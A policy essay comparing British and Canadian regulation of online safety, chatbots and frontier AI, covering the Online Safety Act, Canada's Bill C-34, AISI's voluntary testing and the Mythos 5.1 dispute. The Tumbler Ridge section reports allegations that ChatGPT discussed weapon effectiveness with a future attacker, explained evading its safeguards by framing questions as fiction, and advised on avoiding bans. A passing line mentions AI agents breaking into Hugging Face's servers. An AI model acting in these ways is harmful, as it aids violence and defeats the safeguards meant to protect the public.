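Online safety concerns what happens to people who use internet services: what they see, who can contact them, and how hard it is to stop scrolling. AI safety concerns how AI models behave and whether people can control them. Cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computers and data. A stranger who grooms a 12-year-old through a game creates an online safety problem even if the game contains no AI and nobody has hacked it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, AI safety and cybersecurity both failed, but no user came across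 anything harmful. British MPs also treat the subjects separately. On 8 September, eight days before the Liverpool meeting, the culture and digital secretary, Lisa Nandy, made a statement on protecting children online. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the Commons then moved on to its next item, artificial superintelligence.

AI and online safety overlap most in chatbots. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the model has behaved in a way its developer presumably tried to prevent, and a child has come to harm through an online service. Legislators designed online safety law mainly to deal with people posting things that others see. A chatbot writes the harmful message itself, in private, so there is no other user to ban and no post to take down. Ofcom, the British communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now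 using AI chatbots* (2026) that eight in ten British children use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that some in both groups turn to them for companionship.

### How the Online Safety Act works

The Act covers services on which users can see each other's content, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. Companies that run the first two kinds of service must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content when they learn of it. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also protect them from some legal material, such as posts that encourage eating disorders. Services that carry pornography must use effective age checks. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying. Ofcom judges a company's systems and does not rule on individual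 posts. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to have the service blocked in Britain.

The children's duties took effect in July 2025, and the early results are disappointing. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a House of Lords transcript, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content after nine months. Nine months is a short time to redesign large services, but the finding is a reason to doubt that further duties will help children quickly.

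A chatbot falls under the Act only if it fits one of the three categories. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that many standalone chatbots do not, unless they let users interact with each other, search the internet or generate pornographic material. But if a user posts a chatbot's output on social media, Ofcom treats it like anything else the user posts. According to Katten, another law firm, Ofcom has already used these rules to investigate X, over the Grok chatbot, and Novi, the company behind an AI service called Joi.com. A chatbot's legal position can therefore depend on whether it searches the web, which has little to do with how it might affect a lonely teenager.

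The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers close this gap. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) lists the Act's other main changes: platforms must take down intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent, and "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, are now criminal. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the new power over AI lets ministers make rules for any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. Ministers can act against illegal output and against the use of AI to commit or assist the most serious offences listed in the Online Safety Act.

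On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) by DCMS, Nandy's department. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the plans extend to image generators and coding tools. But the plans concern illegal content, and a chatbot that persuades a child to stop seeing friends may break no law even though it does great harm.

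### The British ban for under-16s

On the same day, Nandy laid regulations before Parliament that would stop children under 16 from holding accounts on many social media services from 26 May 2027. Starmer's government had announced the ban in June, in DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), and Burnham kept it. He described it as "putting children before the profits of tech giants".

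Under the test in DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), a service is covered if it has an endless feed and lets users view other users' content. A service without an endless feed is also covered if it combines persuasive features, such as visible likes or algorithmic recommendations, with prominent ways for users to interact. The government expects eleven services to meet this test: YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Messaging apps, Spotify and Duolingo would stay open to children. Ofcom has until 7 May to name the large services covered, and both Houses of Parliament must still approve the regulations, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

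None of the eleven is a standalone chatbot, and a one-to-one chatbot would not meet the first part of the test because it doesn't show users other people's content. In June, Stanciuc (2026) expected the curbs to cover chatbots too, in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*. As things stand, a 15-year-old will lose an X account in May but could keep talking to an AI companion in another app. By May, the government also plans to lay further rules on livestreaming and contact with strangers, and to introduce default overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds.

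### Canada's bill

Canada has been trying to pass an online harms law for more than five years. Bill C-36, introduced in June 2021, dealt with hate speech and lapsed at that year's election. Bill C-63, introduced in February 2024, would have created a regulator for social media, but it also proposed penalties of up to life imprisonment for hate-motivated crimes, and much of the argument was about those penalties. It lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. Carney's government separated the two subjects, putting new hate offences into Bill C-9 in September 2025 and introducing Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026.

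C-34 would set up a Digital Safety Commission and give companies duties over seven kinds of harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence and content that foments hatred. Companies would have to take down only intimate images shared without consent and material that sexually victimises children. For the other five kinds, they would have to reduce the risk that users see the content and publish a "digital safety plan" explaining how. The bill would also set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on social media services that the cabinet names, though the Commission could exempt a company with adequate safeguards for children.

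Unlike C-63, the new bill covers chatbots directly. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service partly by whether people can use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify. Its operator would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot:

- poses as a human being, or as a doctor or lawyer whose advice the user might rely on;
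- manipulates users into an emotional attachment that could cut them off from other people or from reality;
- encourages suicide, self-harm or violence.

Much of this is legal behaviour, so the Canadian bill goes further on chatbots than the British plans. It is also much closer to AI safety, since a company can comply only by changing how its model behaves. Its maximum fines are lower than Britain's. A company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion could ordinarily be fined up to $300 million (3%), or $500 million (5%) if a court convicts it of an offence such as defying the Commission. Ofcom could fine the same company $1 billion (10%).

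None of this is law yet. MPs began debating the bill in principle on 21 October, and a House of Commons committee has since heard witnesses. The committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian policy blog MediaPolicy.ca. The governing Liberals have the majority they need to pass the bill.

What the bill will require is less certain than whether it will pass. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and one of the bill's most persistent critics, counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a Commission that does not exist yet. Some delegation is normal, and the British Act leaves a great deal to Ofcom's codes, but Canada has not yet settled even how many users a chatbot must have before the law applies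 to it. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, said more kindly in The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) that the bill's effect depends on the details.

The Commission's proposed mandate includes working with its counterparts abroad. If Britain and Canada want to cooperate on online safety, Ofcom and the Commission would be the obvious bodies to do it, but the Commission does not exist yet.

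### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the eight dead included five pupils at the local secondary school.

OpenAI said it banned the ChatGPT account of the attacker, Van Rootselaar, in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, after its systems flagged the account for violent content. The company considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no imminent and credible risk of serious harm to others. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

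What ChatGPT told the attacker is less certain. In September the American magazine Mother Jones described conversations in which the chatbot discussed the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and explained how to bypass its safeguards by presenting violent questions as fiction. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and the Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) calls these interactions alleged. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting, which may eventually make the transcripts public.

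Canadian ministers met OpenAI soon after the attack. The company then said that it would have reported the messages under its new protocols, and promised to set up points of contact with Canadian police. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, AI minister Evan Solomon replied that he still lacked detail and expected to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government also recalled its expert panel on online safety, which sat from March to May, and C-34 followed in June. Ottawa said the Mother Jones report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

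Neither country's law would probably have required OpenAI to call the police. Britain's Online Safety Act obliges companies to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but it contains no such duty for threats of violence. Part of ChatGPT may count as a search service because it can search the web, but the duties on search services concern what users find. If ministers extend the illegal-content rules to chatbots, OpenAI might have to stop its model from helping someone plan a murder, but it could still ban that person without telling anyone.

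C-34 comes closer. If a user expressed an intention to kill, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. That might have helped, though the duty depends on the user expressing an intention, and someone who claims to be writing a novel has arguably not done so. The Commission would also have to publish guidelines on when a company *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The bill refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, which looks like a lower threshold than the one OpenAI applied in 2025. The guidelines would not be binding, and the bill sets no penalty for ignoring them, but a company would have to disclose in its safety plan any criteria it has for going to the police. Later regulations could perhaps make reporting compulsory, because the bill obliges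 chatbot companies to take any measures that regulations prescribe for such situations.

A low threshold for reporting users to the police would produce many false alarms. If ten million Canadians used a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them wrote something that met the threshold in a year, the police would receive 1,000 reports. Nearly all would be about people who were never going to hurt anyone, and the police would have to find the dangerous one among them. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

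### The dispute over the rules

The main argument for regulation is that voluntary action has already been tried for a long time. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that it has not kept pace with the harm, and notes that one in four Canadians aged 12 to 17 has reported being cyberbullied. In Britain, nine in ten parents who responded to a government consultation backed a ban for under-16s, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). People choose whether to answer a consultation, so support among all parents may be lower, but a measure with anything like that support is hard for a politician to oppose.

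Critics who raise free-speech concerns accept that children need protection but object to the methods. A ban on accounts also keeps teenagers out of lawful discussion, and MediaPolicy.ca considers Canada's ban vulnerable to a challenge under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, as a similar ban proved to be in the French courts. The American think tank ITIF argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that bans and age checks cut children off from the benefits of social media without targeting the risks. Canadian Conservatives are more worried about the bill's definition of hate, which is broader than the one in criminal law. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars may delete anything it is unsure about.

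Supporters reply that C-34 sends nobody to prison and lets companies stop promoting hate speech instead of removing it. Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, asked the committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" This is a good answer to the complaint about hate speech but a weaker one on the ban, which stops a 15-year-old from posting at all. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) acknowledges that the bill engages freedom of expression, which Parliament can limit under the Charter only if it can justify doing so. Under one clause of the bill, social media companies need not take steps that unreasonably restrict users' expression. There is no matching clause for chatbots, perhaps because a chatbot's words are not a person's speech, but people who ask a chatbot about terrorism for a history essay have an interest in getting an answer.

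The privacy objection is that a company cannot exclude children without checking adults' ages too. The British government says many adults won't need a new check, for instance because they have a very old account or a linked credit card. In Canada, MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to confirm most adults' ages from their search and posting history. The rest would have to show a document or have their face scanned. C-34 would require companies to use this data only for the check and then destroy it, which is a serious safeguard, but data can leak before it is destroyed. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled disputes about age. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested to the committee that Canada delay the ban until the Commission can approve safety plans, so that fewer services need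 to check ages. The cabinet could do this without amending the bill, since the ban applies only to services the cabinet names.

*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by the Canadian civil-liberties group JCCF, makes a different privacy argument. The group argues that a chatbot company has to examine every conversation to find the few that express an intention to kill, and that people who know this will stop asking about difficult subjects. The article overstates part of its case, because the bill's crisis clause directs the user to sources of help and does not send the conversation to anyone. Another clause states that the bill does not require companies to search for harmful content. Still, the group is right that a chatbot can't respond to a threat it has not detected. The best reply is that companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's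 account through its own monitoring, without any law requiring it. The bill would at least make companies publish how they decide when to involve the police.

American objections are partly about speech and partly about who pays. In February 2025 Trump told officials to look for British and European policies that push American technology companies towards censorship. That August 4chan, an American message board with no offices in Britain, sued Ofcom in an American court. Its argument is strong. American law protects most of what it publishes, and if every country could fine any website its citizens can reach, all websites would have to follow the strictest country's rules. The British reply is that the Act concerns users in Britain, whatever the company's nationality, just as foreign carmakers have to meet British safety standards. Companies that don't want to comply can block British visitors.

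Ofcom will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or money in Britain, so its main recourse is to have the site blocked. Google, Meta and OpenAI have offices in London and more to lose. The US government can also retaliate on their behalf. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The Carney government has not given way on Bill C-34 so far. It opened the main debate on it in October 2026, about two months after the latest talks with Washington collapsed.

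## Governments and AI companies working together

Downing Street's readout endorsed cooperation with the technology sector. Such cooperation could mean anything from a minister asking for a company's opinion to a court fining the company for breaking the law.

### Five forms of cooperation

Consultation is the weakest form. Officials ask companies what they think of a policy, and neither side owes the other anything afterwards.

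Voluntary commitments are promises that companies have no legal duty to keep, so a company that breaks one may be embarrassed but cannot be fined. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to release a model that exceeded it.

Agreed access means a company lets government staff test a model, usually before release. The government can then check the model instead of relying on the company's account of it. The company still decides whether and when to hand over the model, and how much help to give.

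An industry code backed by a regulator is firmer. Companies usually help write the code, and following it is the easiest way to show that they comply with a law. The EU has such a code for general-purpose AI models. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

Legal duties bind AI companies most strongly. Parliament decides what companies must do, and a regulator or court can punish those that don't comply, whether or not they agreed to the rules.

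| Form | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Routine | Routine |
| Voluntary commitments | Promises made at the 2023 and 2024 AI summits | The same, plus a national code since September 2023 |
| Agreed access | AISI tests some frontier models before release | Much less developed; the Canadian AI Safety Institute mainly does research |
| Code backed by a regulator | For online safety only | None in force for AI |
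| Legal duties | General laws, such as data protection | General laws, such as privacy |

Britain has access to frontier AI models through agreements with companies, while Canada relies mostly on voluntary commitments. Neither country has legal duties that apply to a company because its model is especially capable.

### Britain's existing regulators and voluntary testing

Britain's approach dates from a policy paper that Rishi Sunak's government published in March 2023. The paper set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions), which the government asked existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The Information Commissioner would deal with personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The paper did not create an AI regulator or propose an AI law.

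This makes sense for many uses of AI. A regulator that understands hospitals is probably a better judge of a diagnostic tool than an AI regulator that doesn't. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls the approach adaptable and grounded in context, but finds that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to carry it out.

Regulation by sector works much less well for frontier AI. A bank's regulator can oversee its credit-scoring model, but a general-purpose model that can score loans, read X-rays and write malware doesn't belong to any one sector. It may also be dangerous before anyone has bought it.

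The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, covers part of this gap. Its staff try to get a model to do harmful things, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and tell the developer what they found, ideally in time for a fix. In its follow-up to the 2023 paper, also called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government said it was the first in the world to publish a formal assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and has drawn good technical staff into government for less than companies pay.

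AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and its access has been patchy from the start. In 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite the agreement reached at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The House of Commons science committee, according to Wired-Gov, asked the next government to name those developers publicly, which is about the harshest penalty available under a voluntary system.

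### The calls for a British AI bill

The Labour Party came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill, despite pressure from several groups in Parliament during 2026.

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker asked the government to give the 2023 principles legal force. The speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

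The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill on 14 September, two days before Burnham met Carney. Its members were mostly worried about harm from ordinary use. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), they cited examples including software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. They found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. They also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a problem.

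*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, as wanting a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". Sobel was also behind a separate private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. People who say they want "an AI bill" can therefore mean very different things. One bill might ban superintelligence and another might improve liability rules for cases such as a worker wrongly accused by software, but neither would solve the other's problem.

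The most thorough proposals came from the Commons business committee. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Announcing the inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said, "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

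Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no government right to obtain a model for testing, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no government power to halt a release. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. It also asked what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, since testing is voluntary and the company currently decides.

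The committee wanted targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and it thought all five might be necessary. It argued, partly on economic grounds, that people won't adopt AI they don't trust and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made a similar point in evidence published by UK Parliament, saying that Britain could capture the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust, but he and the committee disagree about whether trust requires a law.

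Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. In October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports that the government was preparing to call for international regulation. Burnham now wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

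This order is reasonable because most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the business committee noted. If Britain legislated first, it might also have to rewrite its law to fit whatever the G20 agreed.

Even so, Britain could close several of the ten gaps without foreign governments' help. It could protect whistleblowers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, or require companies that sell AI in Britain to report serious incidents. Waiting also makes British law depend partly on Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged from Burnham's first four months in office that the timetable could shift dramatically anyway.

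### Canada after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada came much closer to a general AI law. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's main privacy law for businesses. The Act was mostly about "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

- assess the risk that it would cause harm or produce biased results, and take steps to reduce that risk;
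- check that those steps were working, and keep records;
- publish a plain-language description of the system;
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm, or was likely to.

The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit, and made a company stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The maximum fine for most offences would have been $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the most serious offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that caused serious injury, it would have been $25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

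The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies couldn't tell whether the law would apply to them. It was also introduced five months before ChatGPT was released. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI. Critics also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would police it. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill when it lapsed in January 2025, along with Trudeau's online harms bill.

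Carney's government did not revive the Act, but a voluntary code for generative AI remained in place. Champagne had launched it in September 2023 to cover the period until the Act took effect. Companies that sign the code promise, for example, to test their systems against deliberate attack and to make sure that people don't mistake a chatbot for a human. Cohere signed it. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, one of Canada's largest technology companies, said publicly that the country needed builders and not more referees.

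Privacy law covers some of the same issues. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts began a joint investigation of OpenAI in 2023 over its use of personal information. The federal law behind the investigation dates from 2000 and lets the commissioner recommend changes but not impose fines, a limit Bill C-27 would have changed. Privacy law governs how companies handle people's data, and does little to address the risk of a model that can hack into a power station.

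Ottawa's AI strategy has been mainly economic. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, appointed a task force and gave it 30 days to help renew the strategy, while a public consultation drew more than 11,000 responses. The federal budget that November set aside roughly $900 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure, which should make Canadian researchers and companies less dependent on American suppliers. Such funding gives Ottawa influence over companies that want it, but very little over OpenAI or Anthropic, which can raise far more elsewhere.

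By late 2026, Ottawa was seeking binding rules for AI companies only in its online safety bill, which included duties for chatbots. That may reflect the Tumbler Ridge shooting more than any general theory of regulation. But Canadian ministers have also noticed frontier AI. Jones reported that Champagne, finance minister by 2026, called an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

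### The case for partnership and the objections

The argument for partnership is that neither AI companies nor governments can manage the risks alone. The companies have the models and know the most about them, while governments have legal authority, secret intelligence and a duty to the public.

AI companies know things that others don't. Only OpenAI can read all of its models' reasoning, for example, and only Anthropic knows exactly how much of its research AI is doing. But a company that supplies a government with facts can also steer the government's conclusions. In September the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and independent testing just as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public and the American midterm elections approached. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency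 that the companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook went further in the Hürriyet Daily News version of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). He argued that the largest companies were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason".

British parliamentarians had similar worries. In the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a committee urged the government to guard against regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulators. More recently, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and intended to keep that post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this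 "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

The companies have answered some of this criticism. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. The break-ins of July 2026 were real, and they did not obviously help the companies' reputations. The MPs' report contains the rules that would constrain the companies most, such as a power to halt a release.

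The better protection against capture is to get information from more sources. AISI can test models, independent evaluators can check companies' claims, and former employees can describe what they saw, as they did for Byrne's committee. This protection is limited because AISI and the independent evaluators also depend on the companies for access.

Governments know things that companies don't. The business committee noted that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has described hostile actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. A company might see one suspicious conversation without knowing that the user is already under investigation.

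It is less clear that governments use their authority well. Ministers who are supposed to restrain AI companies also want their investment, and the human rights committee found that the British government had concentrated on growth. A government can also have authority without the competence to use it. The American government has far more power over the companies than the British government does, but its counterpart to AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

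These are good reasons to want better governments, but they don't show that companies should decide instead. Voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's board. The business committee argued on these grounds that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

Even if governments and AI companies need each other, that doesn't mean their cooperation should be voluntary. A drug company knows its new drug better than any regulator does, and the regulator depends on the company's data. But the regulator doesn't rely on the company's goodwill, because the company has to run trials and hand over the results before it can sell the drug.

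Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that drug regulators know what a trial should measure. For frontier AI, nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable, which is the first of the business committee's ten gaps, and nobody has a test that would show a model is safe. A law that fixed the tests in 2023 would probably be out of date by now. Voluntary cooperation has let AISI change its methods without asking Parliament.

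This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against a legal right of access, because Parliament could require companies to provide their models and let AISI decide how to test them. The case for partnership therefore supports some kind of cooperation but doesn't show that it should be voluntary, a question that Downing Street's sentence from Liverpool also leaves open.

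### When a company withholds a model

Britain's voluntary system had failed once by the time of the Liverpool meeting. In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model, to some American organisations without giving it to AISI first. Jones reported that the company had never bypassed the British testers before. In response, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

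A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, days after Mythos 5.1 came out.

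The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the US had reversed its decision, but gave no reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report. Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, but it is not clear whether British lobbying influenced the reversal.

If a company kept refusing, the British government could start by publicly naming it. That would be easy, but it would put little pressure on a company that could blame the White House. Government departments could also stop buying the company's products. This would put more pressure on the company, but if its model were unusually good at finding security flaws, the government's own cyber defenders would lose the use of it.

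AISI could also wait and test the model after release. British testers could have learned something about Mythos 5.1 by testing the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos as the same model with looser safeguards. But Fable's extra safeguards are meant to block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which are the tasks AISI would most want to try. Waiting is even more dangerous if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

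Existing law is little help. The Information Commissioner can demand information about personal data, and Ofcom about illegal content, but neither can take a model and test whether it would help someone make a weapon. Ministers could ask Parliament to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Parliament can pass a law in days when it has to. That would probably work on a reluctant company that wanted British customers. It wouldn't have worked with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was releasing the model only in the United States and had no British sales of it to lose. And if the US government had turned its request into a legal ban, Anthropic would have had to break American law to obey Britain.

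A legal right of access would still be useful in more ordinary cases. It would stop a company from quietly dropping out because testing was inconvenient, and a company that wanted to cooperate could cite it if its own government objected.

Ottawa would have fewer options. Even the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have given the minister no general right to test a model before release. The online safety bill deals with what chatbots do to their users. Canada could complain, withhold contracts or ask Britain for AISI's findings, but AISI would have none if the company had refused it too. Canada was also in a poor position to ask Washington for favours after their trade talks collapsed. In a case like Mythos 5.1, both governments would end up trying to persuade the White House, and Britain would have the better chance.

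### The White House accord

On 29 September, during the dispute over AISI's access, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies committed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

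The accord is near the weak end of the scale because it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" in its headline and adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

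On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The common minimum standards for their internal controls, against which they will be audited, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

AISI tests models, while an auditor under the accord could look at how a company is run, including who may use a powerful model before its release and whether the board hears about problems. The business committee wanted controls on internal use of unreleased models, which AISI can't impose. But a company will hire its own auditor, whereas it doesn't choose or pay AISI. Accountancy has long had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning large fees from it. Minimum standards would help, provided that somebody other than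 the companies writes them.

Neither Britain nor Canada is a party to the accord, but both could benefit from it, because a model made safer in California is also safer for people in other countries. Companies may also find the accord harder to ignore than the promises they made at Bletchley Park or Seoul. Over the summer, as Jones reported, the Trump administration imposed an export ban on the previous generation of Mythos. A company that misses the 31 December deadline will not break any law, but it will have let down a government that can stop it from selling to customers abroad.

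## British and Canadian cooperation on AI safety

Carney's office said that he and Burnham agreed in Liverpool to "deepen" cooperation on AI. By then their governments had been working together on AI safety for more than two years, mainly through their institutes. The governments had announced several agreements but put very little money into them.

### The agreements before Liverpool

According to the Government of Canada's *Dual memorandums of understanding cement Canada–UK science and innovation ties* (2024), the first agreements date from 31 January 2024, when Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, signed two memoranda. One covered science and technology in general, and the other covered compute, the processors, memory, storage and networks that AI developers need to train and run large models.

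The second, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), mostly lists things to explore: researchers' access to compute, its environmental impact, joint research in fields such as biomedicine, and training. It is not legally binding, creates no financial obligations, and leaves resources and timing to be decided later. Progress was slow. In November 2025, 21 months later, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, signed a memorandum with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada to build on the 2024 one (EPCC, 2025).

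Donelan and Champagne agreed a partnership on the science of AI safety on 20 May 2024 (UK government, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, 2024). In the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the governments promised to arrange secondments and share computing resources. Britain's AI Safety Institute would let its Canadian counterpart use its priority access to Britain's public AI computers for joint research. The two would also work with the American institute on "systemic AI safety", or protecting the parts of society that come to depend on AI. Canada had not yet set up its institute when the agreement was made, and launched it that November.

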